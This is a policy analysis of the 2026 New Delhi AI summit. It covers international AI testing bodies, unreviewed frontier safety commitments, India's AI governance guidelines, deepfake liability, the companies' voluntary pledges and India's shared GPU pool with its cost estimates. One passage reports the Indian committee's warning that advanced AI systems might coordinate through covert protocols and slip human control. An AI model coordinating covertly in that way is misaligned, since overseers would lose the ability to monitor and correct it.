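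The Dutch prime minister and the head of the European AI Office both spoke at the side event, so it could matter even with a few hundred people attending, but the participants had no text to negotiate.

Government testing bodies had their own forum, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members dropped "safety" from the name. The UK government announced the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and became the network's coordinator. India is not one of the members, which are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

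The network planned to meet at the summit to compare lessons and agree on priorities, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, but it is unclear whether the meeting took place. On 13 February, a few days before the summit, the network published the testing practices its members agree on. Under these practices, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, explain it well enough for others to repeat it, and state how uncertain the result is. They should also consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures, which was one of India's main concerns.

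These practices would improve almost any test, but they leave the hardest decisions open. Members had not agreed on what evaluators should test first when money and staff are short, or on how much to publish when the details of a test might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. The list also doesn't cover what a government should do about a model that fails a test.

The United States stayed in this network and hosted its December meeting, though it had withdrawn from the safety report. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents the American role as a way to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. This suggests that Washington objected more to international statements about risk than to joint work on testing.

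### No review of the Seoul promises

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Samsung were among the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). In Abraham's summary, they promised to decide which risks would be intolerable, test models before and after release, protect unreleased models from theft, and withhold any model whose risks they could not reduce enough.

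There is no sign that governments reviewed these promises in New Delhi. The new commitments that companies announced there concern usage data and languages, and Perrigo found no overt mention in them of the earlier summits' work on risk.

A review would have had plenty of material. Twelve companies published or updated their plans for managing frontier risks in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues describe how three of them applied theirs to biological and chemical weapons that year. OpenAI treated two of its products as "high capability" as a precaution. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of capability. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning under the company's rules.

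In each case the developer judged its own model and chose its own precautions. Governments could have asked whether the precautions worked and why three companies were using three different scales. They did not, and this is better evidence that the summit neglected catastrophic risk than the word missing from the declaration, because it concerns promises that companies had already made at earlier summits in the series.

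### From New Delhi to the UN and Paris

The optimistic reading is that governments moved the subject to more suitable forums. The UN, the forum with the widest membership, held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, as part of the process that Michael Kratsios had attacked in New Delhi. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), all 193 member states took part. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four themes.

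A new UN scientific panel, which Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report there. The panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. The chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. Bengio's other team had also declined, so governments now have two scientific assessments of frontier AI without policy recommendations.

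The UN's consultations also showed that governments widely shared India's priorities. They were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A change of venue will not by itself change governments' priorities. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

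India's own statement was firmer on safety than its summit had been. Kirti Vardhan Singh, the junior foreign minister, called for human oversight, respect for human rights and the prevention of misuse, IANS reported. He said the New Delhi summit had reflected these principles, but the summit's declaration mentions none of them.

On 9 November, a smaller group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which deals with frontier safety more directly than anything in India's declaration. The signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United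 States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call came from Emmanuel Macron, whose own summit had done much to push frontier safety aside.

On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The deadline leaves time for both the UN's New York session and the next AI summit. But the United States, home to the main frontier developers, rejects global governance of AI, so it looks unlikely to be part of such a framework by then.

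### Testing at home

Much of the practical work on frontier models has moved to national governments. In May the American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June President Trump signed an order creating a classified process to identify the most advanced models. Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release.

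Kratsios had dismissed "speculative risks" in New Delhi less than four months earlier. His government was evidently willing to treat some frontier risks as national security matters, though it didn't want other countries to have a say. The American arrangements go some way towards the government testing agreed at Bletchley. But Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't mention testing, and it is unclear how the early access will connect to the existing evaluations.

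National control also creates a new problem for other countries, which can't easily tell whether a government has delayed a model for safety or for commercial advantage unless they see some of the evidence. After the American government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many members of the Pax Silica supply-chain pact wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

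The safety report's three categories of risk also appear in Chinese AI law, experts said at a Brookings discussion in July. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of AGI. China is building the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries have agreed to establish. The experts noted that it had no Western members and saw few clear commitments in it.

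The idea that the risk agenda moved elsewhere is therefore mostly right about science and testing, which continued and in some places grew, but much less convincing about diplomacy. In none of these later forums have the United States and China reached an agreement on loss of control like the one at Bletchley. The United States took part in the UN meeting at a low level, neither country signed the Paris Call, and each is building its own group of partners.

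### What Geneva could take up

The Swiss hosts have included safe AI among their priorities for June 2027, which makes it easier to put catastrophic risk back on the agenda than it was in New Delhi. Tejas Bharadwaj, in the collection by Singh and colleagues, sees little willingness to create a global watchdog like the nuclear inspectorate. He suggests that Switzerland start by working out what "secure" and "trustworthy" would require developers to do, since governments have endorsed both words without defining them.

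His more ambitious idea is an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, to audit AI models for the whole world. Testing a frontier model is expensive, so only large companies and a few governments can do it properly. A shared laboratory could check models for dangerous abilities and for failures in neglected languages, and would give poorer countries access to the results. This would combine India's interest in access with the Bletchley summit's focus on frontier risk.

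The laboratory would need the developers' cooperation, and some governments would resist sharing information about cyber or biological capabilities. A review of the Seoul promises would be much easier to arrange. The companies have already said what they would do, and the Swiss could ask each of them to report on it in Geneva.

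## India's governance guidelines and the companies' voluntary commitments

India had no AI law when the summit began and no plan to pass one soon. In November 2025, MeitY had published *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), in which an expert committee concluded that at this stage "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed". At the summit, thirteen AI developers made voluntary commitments. Both the guidelines and the commitments depend on existing law covering the worst harms and on companies dealing with most of the rest without compulsion.

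Balaraman Ravindran led the committee and also chaired the summit's group on safe and trusted AI. The committee's members included Abhishek Singh and Debjani Ghosh, so the people who wrote India's domestic policy also shaped much of what India offered other countries. The committee was revising a January 2025 draft that had drawn more than 2,500 submissions.

### Seven principles

The committee adapted its seven principles from an August 2025 report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. It called them sutras, though they are separate from the summit's three:

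- **Trust is the Foundation:** without trust, people won't adopt AI widely enough to benefit from it.
- **People First:** humans should keep final control over AI systems as far as possible.
- **Innovation over Restraint:** all else being equal, responsible innovation takes priority over caution.
- **Fairness and Equity:** developers should test for discrimination, especially against marginalised communities.
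- **Accountability:** a company's responsibility should depend on its role, the risk and the care it took.
- **Understandable by Design:** users and regulators should get explanations they can follow, where that is technically feasible.
- **Safety, Resilience and Sustainability:** systems should detect problems early and use resources sparingly.

These principles can conflict. A hospital with too few doctors might want a diagnostic tool that nobody has tested on patients like its own. "Innovation over Restraint" favours going ahead, while fairness and safety favour waiting for the tests. The phrase "all other things being equal" doesn't help much, because in hard cases other things are not equal. The committee mostly left these decisions to the regulator for each sector. When the ministry launched the guidelines, the government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, highlighted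 "Do No Harm" as the core principle (MeitY, 2025), although none of the seven principles has that name.

The committee also described AI's dangers much more frankly than the summit's declaration did. It listed loss of control among six categories of risk and warned that advanced systems might coordinate through covert protocols. It recommended human oversight at critical decision points and suggested automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for people to follow, as in algorithmic trading. India's negotiators had this language on loss of control three months before the summit but left it out of the declaration.

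### A deepfake under existing law

The committee wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The Reserve Bank would oversee AI in lending, for example, and the securities regulator would oversee AI in trading. General laws on crime, data and consumer protection would cover much of the rest.

Suppose a man uses an AI app to make a fake sexual video of a colleague and posts it on a social network. The committee's annexes and its discussion of liability point to several laws:

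| Who | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The man | Criminal code of 2023 (*Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita*), sections 294 and 356 | Punishes circulating obscene material and defamation |
| The man, if he also impersonates her to get money | Section 319 of the same code and section 66D of the Information Technology Act | Punishes cheating by pretending to be someone else |
| The social network | Section 79 of the Information Technology Act and the 2021 rules for online platforms | Protects it from liability for users' posts, but requires it to take down unlawful ones |
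| The app's developer | Section 79 of the Information Technology Act | Probably gives it no such protection, because the app generates the content |
| A developer that trained a model on her photographs | Digital Personal Data Protection Act | Requires her consent, with exemptions whose scope is unclear |

The woman has a good case against the man if the police can identify him. The committee recognised that identifying offenders is an obstacle and recommended training police and prosecutors to investigate crimes that involve AI. The woman can also demand that the social network remove the video.

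Her case against the app's developer is the weakest, though the developer could have done the most to prevent the harm by blocking such requests for every user. Losing immunity doesn't make a company liable, since she would still have to show that it broke another legal duty. The committee said the liability of developers that fail to take proper care needed "further deliberations". It wanted Parliament to update the Information Technology Act, which is more than two decades old and groups telecom companies, search engines and even cyber cafes under one broad category, "intermediary".

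The data protection law is also of limited use for now, because it is taking effect over 18 months and parts of it may not apply until 2027. The committee left open how far companies may train models on public personal data, which would matter if the photographs came from her public profile.

The committee also wanted a review of India's law restricting prenatal tests, which is meant to prevent parents from aborting girls, because an AI model that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. It was less critical of the protection against biased hiring software. The laws it listed protect disabled people, transgender people and members of disadvantaged castes and tribes, and one concerns wages. None of them obviously helps a Muslim applicant whom a recruitment tool has marked down for his name. The list is only illustrative, but this kind of discrimination is common enough that the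 omission is worrying.

### Who would do the governing

The committee proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across the government. The principal scientific adviser would chair it, and its members would come from ministries, regulators and official advisory bodies. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief the group on new capabilities, risks and gaps in the law. The AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards, and the committee also wanted it to represent India in the international network of AI safety institutes, which India has not joined.

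This arrangement would help with disputes between ministries, but enforcement would stay with the existing regulators. A bank that misuses AI already answers to a powerful regulator, while an employer using recruitment software or the developer of a general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent. The governance group's suggested members also include no consumer, labour or civil society organisations, so those most likely to hear about harm would have to persuade an official to raise it.

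The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents to find out what goes wrong in practice. Regulators and other authorised bodies could keep local databases in a standard format, and the national system would collect data from them. Companies and individuals could report harm confidentially and without the threat of penalties. Engineers are more likely to describe a failure if it won't lead to a fine, but a company could still hide a failure by not reporting it. India is stricter about cybersecurity incidents, which organisations must report within six hours. The committee could have proposed a similar duty for the most serious AI incidents and kept reporting voluntary for the rest.

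It also favoured *graded liability*, in which a company's responsibility depends on its function, the level of risk and whether it took reasonable care. For example, a lender should bear more of the blame if it uses a credit-scoring model for a purpose the developer warned against, and the developer should bear more if it concealed a known fault. The idea is sensible, but it is only a recommendation, so a court can't yet use it to divide the cost of a wrongly refused loan. The committee also noted, but did not fully adopt, the central bank committee's proposal to be "tolerant" of first-time errors in finance. Regulators could reasonably waive a fine in such cases, but the borrower would still need compensation.

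For most other things the committee relied on voluntary measures, such as transparency reports, outside audits and industry codes. It suggested giving companies that adopt them official certification, technical help and access to *regulatory sandboxes*, controlled trials in which some legal rules don't apply. It also said that companies should run complaint systems in several languages, and that regulators could make some of these measures compulsory as the industry matures.

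### The Indian model at the summit

The government promoted this approach the day before the summit opened. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a background paper, presented it as part of India's ambition to lead in "responsible, inclusive, and trusted AI governance globally". The paper also described the guidelines as released for the summit, although MeitY had published them in November.

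The committee had already suggested that India's approach could benefit the rest of the Global South. Committee member Amlan Mohanty appears to be the Mohanty who made a similar argument in Asianet Newsable's *India's AI Strategy*. He called the framework light-touch and flexible, but said "for very specific risks like deepfakes, the government will intervene". The declaration takes a similarly flexible approach. In the conclusion of the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, endorsers acknowledged that the summit would help to advance "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles".

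The working group on safe and trusted AI produced a separate document, the Guidance Note on AI Governance, which 22 countries endorsed. Organiser's *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026) describes it as a flexible framework for strengthening national governance and institutions, so that AI systems are accountable and serve the public interest. The note's clearest link to India's guidelines is Ravindran, who chaired the group that produced each document. Both also avoid prescribing one kind of law. It is unclear how much else in the note came from India's guidelines.

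India's reliance on existing law is the hardest part of its model to export. India has a central bank with detailed rules on digital lending, a cybersecurity agency and a new data protection act. A government without these can adopt all seven principles but will have nobody to enforce them. The note will be more useful than the principles if it helps such a government build institutions.

### What has changed since November 2025

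The most important change is that India now has binding rules on synthetic content. By 15 February 2026 the government had amended its rules for online platforms to cover deepfakes and other AI-generated material. According to the Press Information Bureau, the amended rules give users ways to complain and platforms shorter deadlines for removing harmful content. In the example above, the social network would have to act sooner on the colleague's complaint. That would limit how many people see the video, but only after the man has made and posted it.

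The change supports Mohanty's account of India's policy. DGA Group similarly described the policy as a combination of light-touch coordination and "selective but strict regulation". The change also shows that the government considered guidance and existing law insufficient for deepfakes, although the committee had cited deepfakes as an example of a harm that existing law can address.

It is unclear whether the governance group or the expert committee has begun work. In February the government still listed both among the recommendations. The action plan divides tasks into short, medium and long term but gives no dates. The drafting committee suggested that within nine to twelve months, by about November 2026, MeitY might publish a schedule for complying with the voluntary measures, but there is no sign of one so far.

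### What thirteen developers promised

On Thursday 19 February, Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments and called the companies' leaders to the stage, where Modi joined them. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from abroad, and BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket from India. None of the eleven is Chinese, although Chinese models are widely used in developing countries.

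Vaishnaw introduced "two significant commitments" and then listed four, but the third and fourth repeated the second with different emphasis, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026).

The companies' first commitment was to analyse how people use their AI systems and publish the results as anonymised totals and patterns, not individual conversations. MeitY wants this evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. If a developer reported that Indian accountants had started using its model to prepare whole tax returns instead of checking single figures, a labour ministry could plan for any effect on jobs before it appeared in employment statistics.

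Such data would be useful but easy to misread. A rise in accounting queries could mean that accountants are getting more done or that their clients no longer hire them. Each company also has data only on its own users, and companies may sort the same task into different categories. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* therefore has a good case for standardised monitoring. However, it attributes the promise on usage data to the summit's declaration, which doesn't mention data.

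The companies also promised to strengthen their tests of how models perform in different languages and cultures, particularly under-represented ones. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call this the first commitment of its kind and credit years of work by researchers and civil society groups, but worry it could become a "box-checking exercise".

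Their main concern is the quality of the tests. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark, and developers often translate tests from English. A translated health test might hardly mention tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in the countries where most tests originate. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed a better test, called Samiksha, with Indian community health workers, who knew what words people use and how long an answer they want.

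Bhatia and colleagues want researchers independent of the companies to run some of the tests, with protection from legal threats if they find something embarrassing. They also want companies that test their own models to publish detailed results regularly. Vaishnaw announced no deadline, minimum number of languages or outside check, so each signatory can largely decide what counts as meeting its commitments.

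It is unclear which of the thirteen companies have published usage data or language tests to fulfil the commitments. Nobody appears to be keeping a public record of what they have all released, which is a serious weakness because the companies mainly promised to publish things. India could easily fix this by asking each company for links to what it has released and posting them on the summit's website before the Geneva meeting.

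### How they differ from the Seoul commitments

The sixteen companies that signed in Seoul promised to hold back models that were too dangerous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among them and also signed in New Delhi, but the two New Delhi commitments concern only what a company learns and publishes about its models. A developer could keep both and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons. Nolan calls the New Delhi commitments "a pair of safety commitments", a description that fits the language tests reasonably well but not the usage data.

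The New Delhi promises are easier to check than the Seoul ones, because an outsider can see whether a company has published a report on usage in India but can't easily tell whether it chose the right threshold for a dangerous model. The New Delhi promises also cover failures that the Seoul ones largely missed, such as bad medical advice in Bengali. They would have been a good addition if governments had also asked whether companies kept their Seoul promises.

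Instead, voluntary agreements have kept accumulating. In September, AI companies agreed at the White House to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems behave as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump and AI CEOs sign AI safety pact* (2026). In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Independent auditing would improve on the New Delhi commitments. But when a company signs several sets of promises in a year, it gets attention for each new set, and few people check whether it kept the earlier ones.

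### Flexibility or statute

S. Krishnan of MeitY said the government would use existing laws where it could and would not hurry to pass new ones, Creative First reported. The best argument for this is that nobody knows enough about AI to write detailed rules that will last. A law designed around chatbots would fit badly now that AI agents carry out long tasks on their own. Even the EU, which has the best-known AI law, was proposing changes to it by November 2025 to reduce bureaucracy, as Singh and colleagues note. Voluntary measures also give regulators evidence about which rules work, and they spare small Indian developers compliance costs that Google could easily afford.

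India's handling of deepfakes is the strongest evidence for flexibility. Because the government could amend rules under an existing act, it had binding rules in place about three months after the committee called for action, whereas a comprehensive AI law would probably have taken years.

The case for a statute is strongest where people can't see the harm. The colleague in the deepfake example knows something has happened to her and can complain, but someone refused a job or a food subsidy by an automated system may never learn that software was involved, so a law against discrimination is of little use to them. Only a legal duty to tell people about such decisions and explain them would reliably help, because the organisations with the worst systems have the least reason to do this voluntarily. Rights groups want binding rules for the same reason, and want them to cover the state too.

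The government's own background paper acknowledged that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability", that liability among developers, deployers and users is unclear, and that people often have no effective way to complain. MP-IDSA supports voluntary mechanisms but wanted them to be accountable, and so far little in India's system would make them so.

On balance, flexibility has worked where the harm is visible and a regulator already has the power to act, but it is a poor substitute for law elsewhere. India could choose something between its present guidelines and a copy of the EU's act. South Korea's AI law, which the committee included in its survey of other countries, concentrates on high-impact systems and transparency and relies on moderate fines. A short Indian statute could require organisations to disclose important automated decisions, report serious incidents and compensate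 people according to the committee's graded system of liability. The rest could stay voluntary until evidence shows that it needs to change.

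## Sharing computing power, data and models

The Democratizing AI Resources working group dealt with access to the chips, data and models behind AI. Its first paper, in the Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting* (2025), warned that the concentration of these resources could marginalize many countries. It suggested shared compute hubs and called for AI resources to become global public goods.

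The summit's critics doubt that this agenda can reduce concentration in the AI industry. CPPR argues that the summit's frameworks work within the industry's existing structure, in which a few companies dominate, and do nothing to change it. Mozilla ran one of the few panels on competition, where its policy chief, Linda Griffin, warned that "dependency-oriented partnerships are not true partnerships".

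### How unequal access is

Rich countries host most of the world's top computing systems, and the gap in spending is even wider. American spending on AI data centres came to $400 billion in 2025, according to Singh and colleagues. The IndiaAI Mission has about $1.1 billion for five years, and not all of that is for computing power.

Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) reports an estimate by Shikoh Gitau, who runs an African technology company, that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to about 5% of that. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so her figures are equivalent to needing about 285 GPUs running around the clock and having access to about 14.

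Gitau also has an index of how ready countries are to use more compute, based on factors such as electricity, skilled people and governance. Nigeria has the highest demand of the countries she studied but scores poorly on power supply and institutions, so more chips alone would not solve its problem.

### The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI

The working group's main product was the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. At its first online meeting, on 6 November 2025, the group had 55 minutes for open discussion, and governments then had a week to send written comments. They had to consider three questions, including what development institutions, technology companies and advanced economies should do to make AI resources affordable.

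Singh and colleagues describe the Charter as a voluntary framework with three aims. The first is to promote access to foundational AI resources, which a government could do by opening a national supercomputer to foreign researchers or publishing a dataset. The second is to support locally relevant innovation, such as a speech model for a language that large companies neglect. The third is to strengthen "resilient AI ecosystems", which could mean anything from training engineers to finding a second supplier of chips.

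India's Ministry of External Affairs calls the Charter "voluntary and non-binding", so a government can endorse it without following any of these examples. The Charter also can't oblige a rich endorser to pay for a poorer one's chips, and neither CPPR nor Singh and colleagues report any money pledged under it. The question of what advanced economies should do therefore still has no firm answer.

One published count lists 22 countries as endorsers of the Charter, and another lists 25 countries and organisations. Both would be right if three of the 25 are organisations. India, Egypt and Kenya led the group and are presumably among the endorsers.

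### How India's shared pool works

India has gone much further at home than the Charter asks anyone to go. Its pool has more than 38,000 GPUs, which private companies own and supply:

1. Companies bid to supply each type of GPU at an hourly price.
2. The government approves suppliers on the basis of the lowest bids.
3. Start-ups, researchers and universities apply for time on the chips.
4. The government approves projects and pays part of the cost.

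Ten companies won places in the first round and offered 18,693 GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). More than two thirds of these were H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. Jio Platforms, part of the Reliance group, and Tata Communications were among the suppliers that joined in this or later rounds. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported that the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours by August. The government had also ordered a supercomputer for one of its data centres in Delhi.

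The pool gives small companies in India access to chips they could not afford to buy, but it does little to reduce concentration further up the supply chain. Business Standard names Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google as the chip suppliers, and all five are American.

### What it costs to train a small model

Suppose a start-up wants to train a language model with 3 billion *parameters* (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on 1 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

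6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^22 operations

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at best. If the start-up achieves 40% of that, the training would take 45 million seconds on one chip, or 12,500 GPU-hours. With 64 chips, it would finish in about eight days.

Users of the pool pay about Rs 65 an hour, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). The lowest bids for an H100 were around Rs 140. The table converts at Rs 93 to the dollar. It includes the average approved project, which received about 39,300 GPU-hours.

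| | GPU-hours | At Rs 65 | At Rs 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | 12,500 | Rs 0.81 million ($8,700) | Rs 1.75 million ($18,800) |
| Average approved project | 39,300 | Rs 2.55 million ($27,500) | Rs 5.5 million ($59,200) |

The last column gives a minimum for the market price, because suppliers' commercial rates would have to be higher than their bids, an official told Business Standard. Every extra Rs 100 an hour would add about $13,400 to the training run. The subsidised price is less certain for H100s, because Rs 65 is a general rate for the pool and the best chips may cost more.

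The start-up therefore saves at least $10,000 on a run, and more if it needs several attempts. That amount could determine whether a university team trains a model at all, but it is unlikely to affect the decision of a company that already pays several engineers.

The scheme is much less suited to frontier models. On the same assumptions, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million GPU-hours. The pool's 38,000 GPUs could finish it in 11 weeks if they were all H100s in one building, but they are of several kinds and belong to more than a dozen companies.

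### Too few chips for the target, too many for the users

At the summit the government promised another 20,000 GPUs, and Singh and colleagues report a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026. In July Ashwini Vaishnaw promised more capacity again, according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). Sahdev put the pool at more than 38,000 GPUs in August, about the same as in February. In October, officials described a new bidding round for 10,000 more. Even if all 10,000 arrived by the end of December, the pool would have about 48,000, less than half the target. India looks certain to miss the target unless the government also counts chips in private data centres.

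Missing the target may not matter much, because the existing chips don't have enough users. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard. The 9.3 million hours approved by August are consistent with that complaint, since they are less than 3% of what 38,000 GPUs could provide in a year. Actual use is probably higher, because the total may leave out time given to developers of the large Indian models the government supports.

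In response, the government is likely to encourage suppliers to sell computing time to anyone in the world at commercial rates. In the new round, it will also buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders in advance and give it to users as they apply.

That guarantee could cost about Rs 50 billion, nearly half the IndiaAI Mission's budget. This assumes five years of continuous use of 10,000 GPUs, or 438 million hours, at the average bid of Rs 115 an hour. The government may negotiate a lower price or buy fewer hours. If demand stayed low, the guarantee would protect the suppliers, and taxpayers would be left with time on ageing chips.

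The government may recover some of its costs from successful companies. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government may take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam, one of the Indian model developers, linked to the subsidised compute the company received. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million.

Sahdev thinks the mission should subsidise data in Indian languages, which foreign companies are less likely to collect, instead of compute. Compute takes over 40% of the budget, according to an analysis he cites by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution. The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls every year regardless of what India spends, and a GPU is nearly worthless after about eight years.

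The low uptake supports his view, because it suggests that something other than the price of chips is holding many developers back. But falling prices only help a country that can get chips. A modest pool of chips inside India is useful insurance against another change in American export rules, although the chips would eventually need replacing.

### Data and models

Data and models are easier to share than compute, because one person can use them without leaving less for others. The IndiaAI Mission runs AIKosh, a public platform for both. Bhashini, the government's language programme, has built open datasets in dozens of Indian languages using recordings and text from the public.

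In her essay for the collection by Singh and colleagues, Charukeshi Bhatt argues that publishing more data isn't enough. Many digitised texts in African languages come from laws and government documents, and researchers found that the language felt alien to native speakers. A model trained on such texts might answer a farmer in legal language. Bhatt wants local language centres to record how people speak and to pay contributors for it as skilled work.

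Her proposal would make datasets more expensive but more useful. Large companies might benefit more than village start-ups, since they can download open datasets just as easily and have far more compute to use them.

Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, argue that the main danger of the summit's approach is that small countries could invest in public data in good faith and end up supplying free training material to the largest companies. They support open-source AI but found no concrete commitments to it in the declaration. They point out that recent trade agreements, including one between India and the United States, do have binding rules on the free flow of data and the protection of trade secrets.

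One proposal is a licence that requires companies using a dataset to pay for its upkeep or share infrastructure in return. Similarly, Wikipedia charges AI companies for convenient bulk access, while its articles remain free to reuse. Communities could also manage their data through cooperatives that negotiate with companies and enforce the terms.

Such licences would deal with concentration more directly than the Charter does. They would be hard to enforce, because a farmers' cooperative would struggle to prove that a company had trained a model on its recordings. Strict terms could also deter the small developers whom open data is supposed to help, though an exemption for small companies and researchers would reduce that problem.

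Some valuable data, such as patients' records, can't be shared openly. Martin Tisné, the founder of the non-profit Current AI, told the session on compute that the lack of innovation in sharing data while protecting privacy was "a complete tragedy".

### Proposals for other countries

Saurabh Garg, the working group's Indian chair, presented a platform called MAITRI, which means friendship in Hindi and stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. Countries could use it to share compute, data and models, and adapt it to their own laws. He said most governments wanted "agency in AI" as well as access. MAITRI was still a proposal at the time of the summit, and it is unclear whether any country has used it since.

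Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance doubted that countries could share chips over long distances, because data takes 50 to 100 milliseconds to travel between India and Indonesia. The delay is a problem for some live services, but it hardly matters for a training run that takes days. His stronger objection was that many governments require companies to process certain data within the country, so a hospital may be unable to send its records to a foreign data centre however fast the connection is. Seow suggested that countries and charities combine their orders to get better prices from cloud companies.

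Tisné warned against "white elephant" data centres that stand idle because a country lacks suitable data, models or skilled people. India's own experience lends support to this warning. He wanted more money for the open-source software that AI depends on, some of which volunteers maintain without pay. Vilas Dhar, who runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, questioned whether countries should build AI infrastructure before all their people have electricity. The summit's main charter has "diffusion" in its title, and Dhar criticised "AI diffusion" by comparing it to trickle-down economics.

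The largest proposal was António Guterres's $3 billion Global Fund for AI. According to a UN report quoted by South Centre, the fund would help every country secure a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". The fund would rely on voluntary contributions, so it has the same weakness as the Charter.

Africa's measured shortage would cost far less to fix. At India's average bid price, 2.5 million GPU-hours would cost about $3 million a year, which a single foundation could pay. Gitau was already negotiating with the UN's development agency and Italy for 1.5 million hours. Her estimate gives donors a specific amount to fund, but the true need is probably much larger, because people who have never had access to a GPU don't plan projects that require one.

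India could supply those hours, which are less than 1% of its pool's annual capacity, and its suppliers are looking for customers. But officials have discussed foreign sales only at commercial rates. Offering African researchers some idle hours at the subsidised price would do more to spread access than endorsing the Charter again.

India already has a smaller partnership with Italy and Kenya. It is meant to expand the use of voice-based AI in African languages with shared speech models and affordable compute, according to the Kenyan ICT ministry's *India Italy and Kenya partner drive sovereign AI adoption across Africa*.

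Before the summit, experts at an Oxford workshop had drawn up a more detailed list of ways to share AI's benefits. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) sets out four:

- **Public AI infrastructure:** India would use its public supercomputers to give partner countries computing credits, host multilingual models and train government teams.
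- **A review of AI in use:** researchers from developing countries would assess its benefits and harms there, as the International AI Safety Report does for frontier risks.
- **Intellectual property:** companies would pool patents or charge poorer countries less, as some drug makers have done.
- **Coalitions based on need:** countries that lack the same thing, such as cloud access or skills, would work together regardless of region.

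The workshop also wanted endorsers of the declaration to commit to open models, representative datasets and responsible licensing. The final text has no such commitment. The partnership with Italy and Kenya fits the fourth proposal well, but the declaration doesn't address patents or licence fees, which governments could have used to put some pressure on the dominant companies.

### Bargaining power in the chip supply chain

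Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India thinks sharing compute within India and securing it from abroad are separate problems. He says in the collection by Singh and colleagues that India's plans mainly address the first. For the second, he wants India to become hard to replace in some part of the supply chain, to give it leverage when it needs chips.

He would first find out what AI data centres will need, from circuit boards and server racks to cooling systems and transformers, and which of these India could make. His model is an order that India's petroleum ministry issued when conflict between the United States and Iran disrupted gas supplies. The order required energy companies to report detailed figures on production, stocks and consumption.

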